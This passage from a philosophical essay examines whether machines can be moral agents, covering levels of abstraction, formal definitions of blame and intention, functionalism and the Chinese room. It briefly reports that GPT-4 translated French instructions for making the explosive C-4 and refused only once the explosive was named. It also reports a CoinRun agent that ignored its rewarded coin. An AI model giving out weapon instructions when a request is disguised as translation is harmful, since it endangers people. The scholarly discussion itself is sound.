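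From these matches, the commission worked out three curves that give a weight to each wavelength. Multiplying a light's power at each wavelength by the corresponding weight, and adding up the results, gives one number for each curve. For example, if *P*(λ) is the light's power at wavelength λ, and x̄(λ) is the first curve, the first number is

*X* = ∫ *P*(λ) x̄(λ) *d*λ

The other curves give *Y* and *Z* in the same way. If two lights have the same three numbers, they should look the same to a person with normal colour vision under the same viewing conditions. The red and green lights from the earlier example come out as follows, with the power of the yellow light set at 1:

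| Light | Power | Note | *X* | *Y* | *Z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green, 530 nm | 0.66 | 514 Hz | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Red, 650 nm | 2.85 | 419 Hz | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Green and red together | 3.51 | both notes | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Yellow, 580 nm | 1.00 | 470 Hz | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The mixture and the yellow light have almost the same three numbers, and the small difference in *Z* makes the mixture look slightly paler. The notes don't show that these lights look alike.

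A blind person could do these calculations without learning what yellow looks like. The results don't even determine what a sighted person sees, since the same light can look orange against a dark background and brown against a bright one. But the system does predict which lights match, because the commission built it from people's judgements about whether lights matched.

None of these descriptions conveys the experience of warmth, sound or colour, so leaving out the experience can't be enough to make a redescription fail. They succeeded because they kept the relations that mattered for their purposes, and the theory of heat also explained why some earlier judgements were wrong.

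Floridi and Sanders instead looked for a level of abstraction at which human beings are agents and earthquakes are not. The commission would have done something similar if it had checked only that its system could tell red from violet. Following the commission's method would mean collecting many pairs of cases that people judge alike or differently, then looking for observable features that reproduce those judgements.

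### Two kinds of model

Tollon reports that Johnson and Miller distinguish two kinds of model. Scientists test a scientific model against the world, whereas an operational model only has to produce the result its makers want. This distinction helps to explain why redescribing heat succeeded. A program that trades shares is an operational model, because its owners care whether it makes a profit, not whether it represents how a human broker thinks. Johnson and Miller argue that such a program shares only a function with the person it replaces, and that calling it a moral agent on this basis would reduce morality to functionality.

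The theory of heat is a scientific model, so it would have been wrong if gases had not behaved as it predicted. By contrast, an infusion pump that learns to give safer doses than a nurse would be a good operational model, but its success would not show that the pump and the nurse have the same kind of agency. The pump might give safer doses because it does something different from what the nurse does.

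The roboticist Alan Winfield, however, wants to find out whether moral behaviour can in principle be modelled on a computer, rather than to build something useful. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. He thinks that ethical behaviour requires an agent to represent itself and others and to predict the consequences of what they do, and he hopes that experiments will show what else it requires. His account is closer to a scientific model, and it could turn out to be wrong. If robots with these abilities still failed to behave ethically, for example, Winfield would have a reason to think he had left something out.

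### What would a redescription have to keep?

The commission had an obvious relation to preserve for colour, which was whether two lights match. A technical definition of moral agency would have to preserve several relations, the most important being those with reasons, excuses, blame and apology.

Suppose the infusion pump revises its own dosing rules, so that Floridi and Sanders would count it as an agent, and then kills a patient with an overdose of morphine. Their description preserves some of the connection between conduct and reasons, because the pump's dose depends on information. It would have given less if it had recorded that the patient was breathing more slowly. But the murderous nurse's reasons involve more than this, because other people can tell her that her grudge against the patient was no reason to kill. We cannot tell from a list of states and transitions which considerations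 are good reasons.

Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, uses a more demanding concept of an artificial moral agent, which must behave correctly and also justify its behaviour by citing the ethical principle it followed. Luthra notes that this differs from Floridi and Sanders's concept. Luthra's concept preserves more of the connection with reasons, since people could at least examine the principle and object to it. However, a programmer could make a pump display "relieve pain" next to every dose, and we would learn nothing from the display about how the pump had set the dose.

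Excuses cause more trouble, because Floridi and Sanders's criterion for a moral agent does not separate the nurse who murders from the one who makes a mistake. Their acts get the same technical description, although people judge them differently. Redescribing colour as sound has the opposite problem, because lights that look alike get different notes.

A black-and-white photograph is a better comparison than a set of notes. A red apple and a green apple may come out the same shade of grey, so we couldn't tell them apart by colour. But it is still a photograph of apples, and it may show their shapes accurately. Similarly, the technical description could leave out something important about moral agents and still be a description of them.

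Floridi and Sanders can still distinguish the nurses when they turn to responsibility, but only by using the vocabulary of wanting, intending and knowing. They left that vocabulary out of their technical definition of a moral agent, so the definition alone can't distinguish the nurses.

Technical terms can also capture part of what people do when they blame someone. Luthra sees it as an advantage of Floridi and Sanders's approach that users can stop using a bad mail filter at once and look for the responsible people afterwards. Withdrawing a filter prevents further harm, as suspending a nurse does. Adaptability captures a little more, since removing a bead from one of MENACE's matchboxes can change what it does next time, as criticising a person can. But when MENACE loses a game, it loses a bead for every move it made, even if only the last one was a mistake. The procedure has no way to identify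 which move was at fault, let alone to decide that a move was reasonable but turned out badly.

Apology is the hardest of the four to fit in. When the murderous nurse apologises to the patient's family, she admits she killed the patient and that it was wrong, and usually implies regret. The family can accept or reject the apology. A pump could print an apology and then change its dosing rules, and a description of states and transitions could easily include both events. But none of Floridi and Sanders's criteria requires a moral agent to be able to recognise that it has wronged anyone.

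Even the connection between an agent and the harm it causes depends on which features the observer chooses to consider. Luthra's example is AlphaGo, a program that may have damaged the world champion's morale by beating him at the board game Go. On Luthra's reading of Floridi and Sanders, AlphaGo is an agent but not a moral agent, because the level of abstraction at which it counts as an agent leaves out its opponent's emotions. An observer who included them might reach a different verdict.

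Not everybody wants to preserve all these relations. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of Poulsen's co-authors, describe an ethical machine as one that can make ethical decisions and act on them, though not in the way that people are thought to. They accept that such a machine lacks the qualities that make people responsible. They welcome this because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want people to blame the designers and builders when something goes wrong. A concept of moral agency that dropped the connection with blame could suit their purposes better.

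Behdadi and Munthe think that the debate focuses too much on the opposition between the standard account and accounts based on function. They propose asking instead how far machines should be included in human practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. Apologies and excuses would then raise practical questions as well as test a definition. People would have to decide whether they should accept an apology from a pump and whether they should let the pump justify a dose, and the two answers might differ. The answers would not settle whether the pump was a moral agent all along, but a hospital could still act on them.

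### An argument or an illustration?

The comparison with colour and sound is unfair to Floridi and Sanders in one respect. A note of 419 hertz is a different event from a flash of red light and can occur without it. But when Floridi describes a person as a system with states and transitions, he is still describing that person, which is more like stating the frequency of the red light than playing a note.

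A critic can reply that not every fact about a moral agent helps explain what moral agency is. The nurse may weigh 60 kilograms, but that has nothing to do with whether she can do wrong. This reply is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the difference between colours and sounds. The critic now has to say which facts about the nurse are relevant and why.

The frequency example does show that a definition isn't necessarily right just because it is precise and preserves a lot of structure. The mapping from light to notes is precise and preserves every ratio, yet it doesn't reveal that red and green light can make yellow. Floridi and Sanders therefore can't defend their definition by its precision alone.

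The example does not show that their definition leaves out anything essential. A critic would have to point to particular losses, such as the difference between the two nurses, and explain why they matter. Floridi could answer that this difference concerns responsibility, which a concept of moral agency need not include. Defenders of the standard account would say that leaving it out is like leaving colour matches out of a theory of colour. Both sides could accept everything about lights and notes and still disagree about this, so for them the comparison mainly illustrates views they already hold. It will not persuade someone who thinks moral agency is more like heat.

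Hardly anyone who hears a note of 419 hertz will think it is red, because we have separate words for notes and colours. Confusion is more likely with machines, because engineers and philosophers both use words such as "agent" and "autonomy". Poulsen's co-author Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, thinks such words often hinder the debate about artificial moral agents, although he suspects that people can't avoid them entirely. Tollon objects to "autonomy" in particular. Engineers use it to mean that a system can operate without human control, while moral philosophers use it for the freedom that supposedly makes a person responsible. A hospital could buy an "autonomous" pump in the engineers' sense, and after a death its managers might talk as if the pump had been free to choose the dose.

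## Can intention and blame be defined formally?

Floridi and Sanders left intention out of their definition of a moral agent. A more ambitious approach would define intention itself in technical terms. If somebody could define what it is to intend a patient's death using only states, inputs, outputs and rules, an engineer could check whether an infusion pump had that intention, and defenders of the standard account might accept the result.

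Several philosophers have argued that intention and blame cannot be defined formally, because every attempt relies on mental states at some point. Computer scientists have written exact definitions of both, but most of these start from an agent's beliefs and preferences, so they do not directly address the philosophers' objection.

### Belief without mental terms

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, held that mental phenomena are directed at objects in a way that nothing merely physical is. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm recast this as a claim about the sentences we use to describe mental phenomena. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" leaves open whether honest men exist, and so does its denial. Similarly, "James believes there are tigers in India"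 leaves open whether there are tigers there.

Referring to the same thing in a different way can also make such a sentence false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower later succeeded Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

Chisholm claimed that we never need sentences like these to describe what is merely physical. People may say that a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12, but they could say instead that it produces a slip marked 12 if you press the right keys. But to describe beliefs and desires, we need either such sentences or special terms that have no use in describing anything physical.

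He supported the claim by showing how attempts to do without mental terms break down. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might say that his body is in a state that will lead to surprise if he does not meet her. But if he meets her and takes her for someone else, he will still be surprised. If we add that he must recognise her, we have used a mental term. He may also think the railway station is the bus terminal, or forget to look for her, and correcting for each of these cases requires another mental term.

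Defining belief by what people say has the same problem. Rudolf Carnap proposed, roughly, that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet before the speaker will apply the word to it. If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund", the fox meets that condition, yet "Hund" does not mean foxes. We could say that Karl must *believe* the thing meets the condition, but that defines meaning in terms of belief, so we can't then use meaning to define belief.

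These failures do not prove that success is impossible. Chisholm claimed only "some justification" for his thesis until somebody succeeds, and he allowed that the simplest expectations of animals and infants might be definable. He considered definitions of one attitude at a time, but a functionalist could define belief, desire and perception together, by how they jointly produce behaviour, and would accept that each definition mentions the others.

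In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that we cannot paraphrase talk of belief in other terms. Unlike Chisholm, he concluded that such talk has no place in a strictly scientific description of the world, though he was happy to use it in daily life. He thought that two translators could produce incompatible translations of a language, each fitting everything its speakers were disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. What a speaker believes would be unsettled in the same way.

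Quine's conclusion gives engineers a reason to leave intention out of their descriptions, but no replacement for it. A jury can convict the murderous nurse without believing that the word "intended" belongs in physics.

### Rationality as a standard

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson tried to explain why the attempts fail. He considered defining the belief that there is life on Mars as answering "Yes" to a certain question. The definition works only if the person understands English, answers on purpose and takes the sounds as a question. However many conditions we add, we need another one that mentions the mind, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires.

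Davidson's deeper reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, was that we attribute beliefs to people guided by an ideal of rationality, and must be ready to revise those attributions as we learn more. Suppose a nurse says that a vial holds salt water, but she locks it in the morphine cupboard and records it in the controlled-drugs register. We may decide that she misspoke or is hiding something, because either would make better sense of everything she does. An engineer who gets an odd voltage reading from a pump may suspect the voltmeter, but she does not correct the reading to make the pump's behaviour seem more rational.

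Davidson concluded that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. He held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no physical description sorts events in the way our mental terms do. He compared this with truth in a consistent language that can express some arithmetic and its own grammar. We can pick out each true sentence in such a language by its grammatical form, but no grammatical description fits all the true sentences and no others.

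He adds that allowing strict laws of this kind would amount to "changing the subject", and critics say the same of Floridi and Sanders. But he admits that there is no clear line between changing the subject and saying something new about an old one. Someone who proposes replacing the ordinary concept of intention with a technical one could therefore accept much of his argument.

Henry Jackman objects in *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* that Davidson's ideal of rationality can mean quite different things, and that the argument depends on confusing them. This is a real difficulty. If the ideal is demanding, people fall short of it every day, yet we still say they have beliefs. If it requires only enough consistency for us to make sense of someone, it is less obvious that nothing in a physical theory could correspond to it.

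### The climber who lets go

A definition of intentional action can fail even if it mentions beliefs and desires. Davidson held that reasons cause actions, so he might have defined an intentional action as one caused by beliefs and desires that would justify it. But his 1973 paper "Freedom to Act" gives a counterexample to that definition.

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's belief and desire would have justified letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally.

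Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that events must at least roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. That may handle this example, because the gunman expected a bullet to kill the victim.

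Davidson thought this would not deal with the climber, whose belief and desire unnerve him so that he loosens his hold unintentionally. There the causal chain goes wrong between the desire and the movement of his hands. Even if we require that the belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold at that moment, this new want could unnerve him too, with the same result. Davidson despaired of stating in general how reasons must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

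*On deviant causal chains* argues that we do not need a general criterion for identifying such chains. A court may not need one, because it can hear evidence about a particular climber and judge whether he chose to let go. But an engineer who wants a test for machines has to specify in advance which routes from a state to an output count as intentional.

### Intention as commitment

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed principles meant both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They were trying to make precise the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what intentions do for people who plan.

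Suppose a nurse intends to give a patient an antibiotic at midnight. Her intention gives her problems to solve, such as finding the key to the drugs cupboard, and rules out conflicting plans, such as going home at eleven. She also keeps track of whether she has succeeded, so if the first vial breaks, she fetches another.

Cohen and Levesque build this from the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

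1. it has the goal that *p* will be true, and believes that *p* is not true now; and
2. it will not give up this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

An agent intends to do something if it has the persistent goal of doing it just after believing that it is about to do it. Requiring this belief excludes some accidents, such as the nurse knocking the vial into the patient's drink. It does not obviously exclude the climber's case, since he may feel his fingers slipping and believe he is about to let go.

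In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent with such goals "fanatically committed". If a doctor cancelled the prescription at eleven, the fanatically committed nurse would still give the antibiotic at midnight. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a weaker commitment, which lasts only as long as some further condition holds, such as the doctor wanting the patient to have the drug.

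*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the requirements that Cohen and Levesque's theory is meant to meet, one of which is that an agent should not have to intend every side effect it expects. In their system, an agent's goals are whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen, and it can choose only among futures it believes possible. A nurse who is sure that morphine will make her patient drowsy therefore has his drowsiness as a goal. But she can drop that goal and keep the goal of relieving his pain, for example if she hears of a painkiller that doesn't cause drowsiness.

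This separates the two effects only if she might change her mind. If she never stops believing that pain relief brings drowsiness, and keeps to her plan until it succeeds, both goals persist until she believes she has achieved them, even though she cares only about the relief.

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief and choice, which they treat as basic. Their theory can help a programmer decide when a robot should abandon a plan, but it does not explain what makes one of the robot's internal states a belief.

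### A formula for blame

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. By changing the value of one variable and solving the equations again, we can work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add probabilities, because agents are often unsure which model is correct, and a utility function, which scores each complete outcome by how much the agent prefers it.

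Blame depends partly on how much difference the agent made. If *a* is what the agent did, *a*′ is something else the agent could have done and φ is the bad outcome, the difference is

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*′))

Here Pr(φ if *a*) is the probability that doing *a* results in φ. If *a*′ would have made the outcome at least as likely, δ is 0. The degree of blameworthiness for φ, relative to *a*′, is

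*db* = δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

The expected cost of an action, *c*, covers things like effort, danger and distress. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger *N* is, the less an alternative's cost reduces blame. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

One of their examples involves an agent standing beside a lever. If the agent does nothing, six people will die. If the agent pulls the lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. Suppose the agent does nothing, and suppose also that pulling the lever would have cost 2, doing nothing costs 0 and *N* is 10. For the death of the sixth person,

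δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

*db* = 0.8 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.64

If *N* were 100, the result would be 0.8 × 98/100, or about 0.78. If *N* were 10 and pulling the lever would almost certainly have killed the agent, at a cost of 9.9, the result would be 0.008. For each of the other five deaths the degree is 0, because pulling the lever would not have affected them.

The formula can also handle negligence, which was awkward for Johnson's version of the standard account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who is too lazy to read a warning about a drug. They think we should judge him by the probabilities he should have had, not the ones he did have. The same applies to the nurse who does not read the warning on the vial. He may think the chance that his injection will kill the patient is 0.001, but if he would have put it at 0.9 after reading the warning, we should use 0.9. Ignoring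 costs, and assuming the patient would have lived without the injection, his degree of blameworthiness is then 0.9. For the nurse whose vial carried no warning, it stays at 0.001.

However, we cannot derive from the formula that a nurse ought to read labels but need not test every vial in a laboratory. People have to decide that before they can choose the probabilities. The formula then makes the consequences of their judgement exact, just as Floridi's threshold function does once people have agreed on a tolerance.

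Some of its results are hard to accept. Suppose the murderous nurse is certain that a colleague would have killed the patient that night if she had not. Her injection then makes no difference to the probability of death, so her degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result in a similar case, pointing out that the killer still intends the death and that people are rarely entitled to be certain what others would have done. But most people would blame this nurse for the death whatever she knew about her colleague.

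Groups cause a related problem. If every fisherman on a coast has good reason to expect that the others will overfish, each can calculate that his own catch makes almost no difference, so he has a low degree of blameworthiness when the stocks collapse. Treated as one agent, the fishermen have a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. The same question could arise for the makers, sellers and users of a faulty pump.

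The formula also leaves out intention. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people, and so kills one person on a side track, is fully blameworthy for that death according to the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might call this responsibility rather than blame. They define intention separately and do not say how to combine it with blameworthiness.

### Telling an aim from a side effect

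Their test for intention is to imagine that an effect would happen anyway. If this would remove the agent's reason for acting, the agent intended the effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on the same idea. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

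The test can distinguish between two nurses who give the same large dose of morphine to a dying man, both knowing that it will relieve his pain and shorten his life. Suppose the first nurse values the relief at 10 and the earlier death at −4. The second wants the man dead, and values his death at 10, his relief at 0 and the trouble of giving the injection at −1.

| | Injecting | Not injecting, if relief would come anyway | Not injecting, if death would come anyway |
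| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First nurse | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Second nurse | 9 | 0 | 10 |

If the pain were going to stop anyway, the first nurse would do better not to inject, so she intends to relieve it. If the man were going to die early anyway, she would still prefer to inject, so his death is a side effect. The results are reversed for the second nurse, who intends the death and relieves the pain as a side effect. Both nurses do the same thing and foresee the same outcomes, but the definition distinguishes them by what they want.

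The full definition has to allow for people who have more than one aim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella because he would gain 50 units of utility from each death. If either were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The definition therefore uses a set of effects that would together remove the agent's reason for acting if they were all going to happen anyway. It also requires that no smaller part of the set would be enough. Without this requirement, the first nurse would count as intending the death. If the relief and the death would both come anyway, not injecting is worth 6 to her, the same as injecting. The requirement excludes the death because the relief is enough by itself to remove her reason for injecting.

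Ward and colleagues write the central condition roughly as

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed as π would have it]

E[*U*] is expected utility, π is the agent's policy, or rule for choosing, π̂ is an alternative policy, and *Y* is a set of effects. The effects in *Y* are part of the agent's reason for choosing π if fixing them would make π̂ at least as good as π, and fixing any smaller set would not.

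Ward and colleagues changed Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention because of cases such as a program that recommends videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app on, which gives the program an excellent score although it did not cause the viewer to fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the viewer to watch only when the viewer falls asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, agents intentionally cause only outcomes that their decisions cause according to the agents' own model of the world.

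Neither definition covers everything the law treats as intended. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers to die, and would have planted the bomb even if the plane had been empty. Under the Model Penal Code, knowing that the passengers would almost certainly die is ordinarily enough for murder. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures only direct intent, so a court using it would need a further rule for people who know what their actions will do.

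### Choosing the variables

It is more troubling that the verdict can depend on how someone draws up the model. Suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that only hitting the man on the side track will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends to kill him.

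This resembles the difficulty with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, where the choice of observables can decide whether something is an agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a partial answer, that the single variable is appropriate if the person pulling the lever cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This gives a reason for choosing one model over the other, but the reason is a fact about the person's mind.

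Their analysis of Davidson's climber also depends on the model. They count an action as intended if the agent had at least two options and expected this one to be at least as good as any other. The climber would rather be rid of the weight, so letting go could pass the test. They reply that once he was unnerved he had no alternative, so he did not intend to let go. That is the right verdict, but we know to remove his alternatives from the model only because we already think he let go from nerves rather than by decision. The definition gives us no way to recognise such cases.

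Weakness of will causes the opposite problem. Davidson thought that people sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse. For example, a nurse who has given up smoking may intentionally light a cigarette although she thinks it would be better not to. If her utilities reflect her judgement, then under the definition she did not intend to light it. We could make the utilities reflect her choices instead, but then we could no longer use them to tell which choices she intended.

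### Reading beliefs and preferences off behaviour

All these definitions take some mental states as given. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need the agent's probabilities and utilities, and they admit that people do not "have" complete sets of either. Their definitions specify exactly how mental states relate to each other, so if we know what a nurse believes and wants, we can use them to work out what she intends. This is useful to someone who already accepts that she has beliefs and desires, but it does not show that moral agency is possible without them.

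A defender of technical definitions could reply that we can work out probabilities and preferences from behaviour. If so, "she thinks the drug is probably safe" would be shorthand for a pattern in the choices she makes or would make, and we could apply the definitions to anything that makes choices.

Ward and colleagues offer a second definition of this kind, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we arrange for the outcome to happen anyway. Researchers had trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the player, the program ignored it and kept going to the end. By this test, the program did not intend to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was, so it passes the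 test.

Applied strictly, the second definition implies that very simple things have intentions. A thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it would leave the heating off if something else kept the room warm. Ward and colleagues recognise that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. They prove that it agrees with their first definition if the system would choose the best policy whatever changed in its environment and departs from an alternative policy only when it gains by doing so, but few people or machines meet both conditions.

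*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' account as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits the second definition better than the first, which compares policies by how good they are for the agent given its beliefs.

The second definition gives a questionable result for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user already had this knowledge, the definition implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

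Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named the explosive, like the nurse who did not know what was in the vial. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" may have shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. Its two answers fit both explanations, but it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives if the first is right, and it may have if the second is.

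The difficulty is general, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to inject a patient who may have a rare sensitivity to morphine. If he has it, the injection will kill him, and otherwise it will relieve his pain. Two sets of beliefs and preferences would give her the same reason to inject:

| | Chance that he is sensitive | Value of his death | Value of his relief | Expected value of injecting |
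| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful nurse | 0.1 | −50 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Callous nurse | 0.5 | −10 | 18 | 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 |

If not injecting is worth 0 in each case, both nurses inject. But if we judge them by their own probabilities and ignore costs, the careful nurse's degree of blameworthiness for a death is 0.1, and the callous nurse's is 0.5.

We could try to tell the two nurses apart by offering a bet that pays £1 if the patient is sensitive. The callous nurse thinks this is five times as likely as the other nurse does, so we might expect her to pay more for it. But if money is worth only a fifth as much to her when the patient is sensitive, the bet is worth the same to both of them. By adjusting what everything is worth in each situation, we can make the two nurses agree about every choice we offer. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that a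 pound is worth the same to someone in either situation. That is often a sensible assumption about what the person wants, but it does not come from her choices.

With a human being such as the nurse, we narrow the possibilities by assuming that she is much like other people, mostly means what she says and has beliefs that fit together. These assumptions are close to the standards of rationality that Davidson thought had no counterpart in physics. People can fail to meet these standards, so we can't treat the standards as rules that describe everything a nurse will do.

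*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies R. A. Duff's legal definition of intention to programs that learn from rewards without building a model of their surroundings. Under this definition, to intend a result, an agent must want it, believe that its action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper considers it plausible that such a program desires what its designers reward, but questions whether "belief" is the right word for a program that has no model of what its actions lead to.

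The first CoinRun program makes even the claim about desire doubtful. Its designers rewarded it for getting the coin, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls finding a generally accepted formal definition of intention an open problem, and notes that a leading textbook described the attempt as "the road to hell". It proposes a definition for agents with perfect information, which avoids the need to work out what an agent mistakenly believes. But we excuse the nurse with the mislabelled vial because he did not have perfect information.

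## Can a machine's internal states be beliefs and intentions?

Formal definitions of intention start from an agent's beliefs and preferences, so we cannot use them to determine whether a machine has beliefs or preferences. Some philosophers think a machine could have them. They keep the standard account, including Johnson's first condition, that mental states must lie behind an action, but they reject her view that computers can never meet it. They could agree with her about the infusion pump and still hold that a more complicated machine would be a moral agent for the same reason the murderous nurse is one.

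### Beliefs as causal roles

The usual support for this position is functionalism, the view that a mental state is any state that plays a certain causal role, whatever it is made of. The mistaken nurse, for example, believed that his vial held ten milligrams of morphine because he had read the label. This belief, together with his wish to relieve pain, led him to inject the contents. If a colleague had warned him about the label, he would have lost the belief and put the syringe down. According to functionalists, any state with causes and effects like these is a belief that the vial holds ten milligrams. A pattern of brain activity plays this role in the nurse, and a pattern of charges on a chip might play it in a machine that reads labels with a camera.

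A functionalist could likewise count a machine's internal state as an intention if it played the role that Bratman thinks intentions play in people's planning, such as making them try again after a failure.

For a functionalist, it also matters how the states inside a system affect one another. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation and looks up the next one. It would talk like a person, but no states inside it combine to produce its replies the way the nurse's belief and wish combined to produce the injection. A functionalist can therefore deny that it has beliefs. To find out whether a machine has beliefs, we may have to examine how it works as well as what it does.

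Daniel Dennett argues that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it really does have them, because there is nothing more to having them. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". For example, someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, whereas tracing its circuits would take far too long. We could also predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay there, so the assumption adds nothing.

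### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rulebook tells him which symbols to send back based on the shapes of the ones he receives, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

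Critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Suppose people then ask him about his favourite food. In English he says hamburgers, but in Chinese he follows the rules and says dumplings. A functionalist could say that his head now contains two sets of beliefs, and that the English-speaking Searle has no access to the second. Searle would deny that the second set exists. The story makes his view vivid, but it will not convince somebody who doubts that the man in the room would know whether the system understood.

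Searle's argument depends on a distinction between original (or intrinsic) and derived intentionality. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates it with a person who sees a dog in a yard and a thermometer that shows 22°C. The person's thought is about the dog whether or not anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is original. The thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people designed the thermometer and use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning.

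This test is harder to apply to a chess program. Suppose the program gives up its queen for an attack that fails. It has not malfunctioned, because it is working exactly as its programmers intended, but most players would say it made a mistake. Searle could reply that it was a mistake only by the standards of people who care about chess.

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argues that natural selection designed our brains, so if having a designer makes intentionality derived, ours is derived too. Searle reasonably replies that natural selection has no thoughts, so our intentionality could not be derived from it. But this doesn't explain where ours came from, or why a machine could not acquire its own in a similar way.

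### Reasons of the machine's own

Thomas Powers wrote about computers and agency with Johnson but later disagreed with her. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) agrees with Searle that a moral agent needs intentional states of its own. He finds Dennett's stance too weak because he wants states that are the machine's reasons, not a convenient way for us to interpret it. But he thinks computers could have such states.

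Powers builds on Davidson to define a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits a moral patient. If Smith wants Jones dead and hits him with a blunt object, Smith's desire and beliefs explain the blow, but they don't explain it if Smith trips and the object strikes Jones. Powers imagines a computer representing that Jones is standing at certain coordinates, that Jones is to be killed, and that it should now use lethal force against him. He thinks we should be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these representations cause it to kill Jones while it is working normally, but not if Jones dies because an electrical surge switches its circuits.

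One objection is that programmers put the representations in the machine. Powers replies by comparing the computer with a child. Parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing, but nobody concludes that the child never has reasons of its own. Powers expects that what future computers learn and experience will likewise help to determine what they do.

Another objection is that an engineer who searched the computer's hardware and software would find no reasons there. Powers answers that a neuroscientist who searched a brain would find none either. Suppose researchers scan a man who has behaved strangely and tell him which parts of his brain were active. They may have learned something, but they have not told him his reasons, which he would give in terms of what he believed and wanted. Powers holds that reasons depend on physical states without being identical to them, in both people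 and computers.

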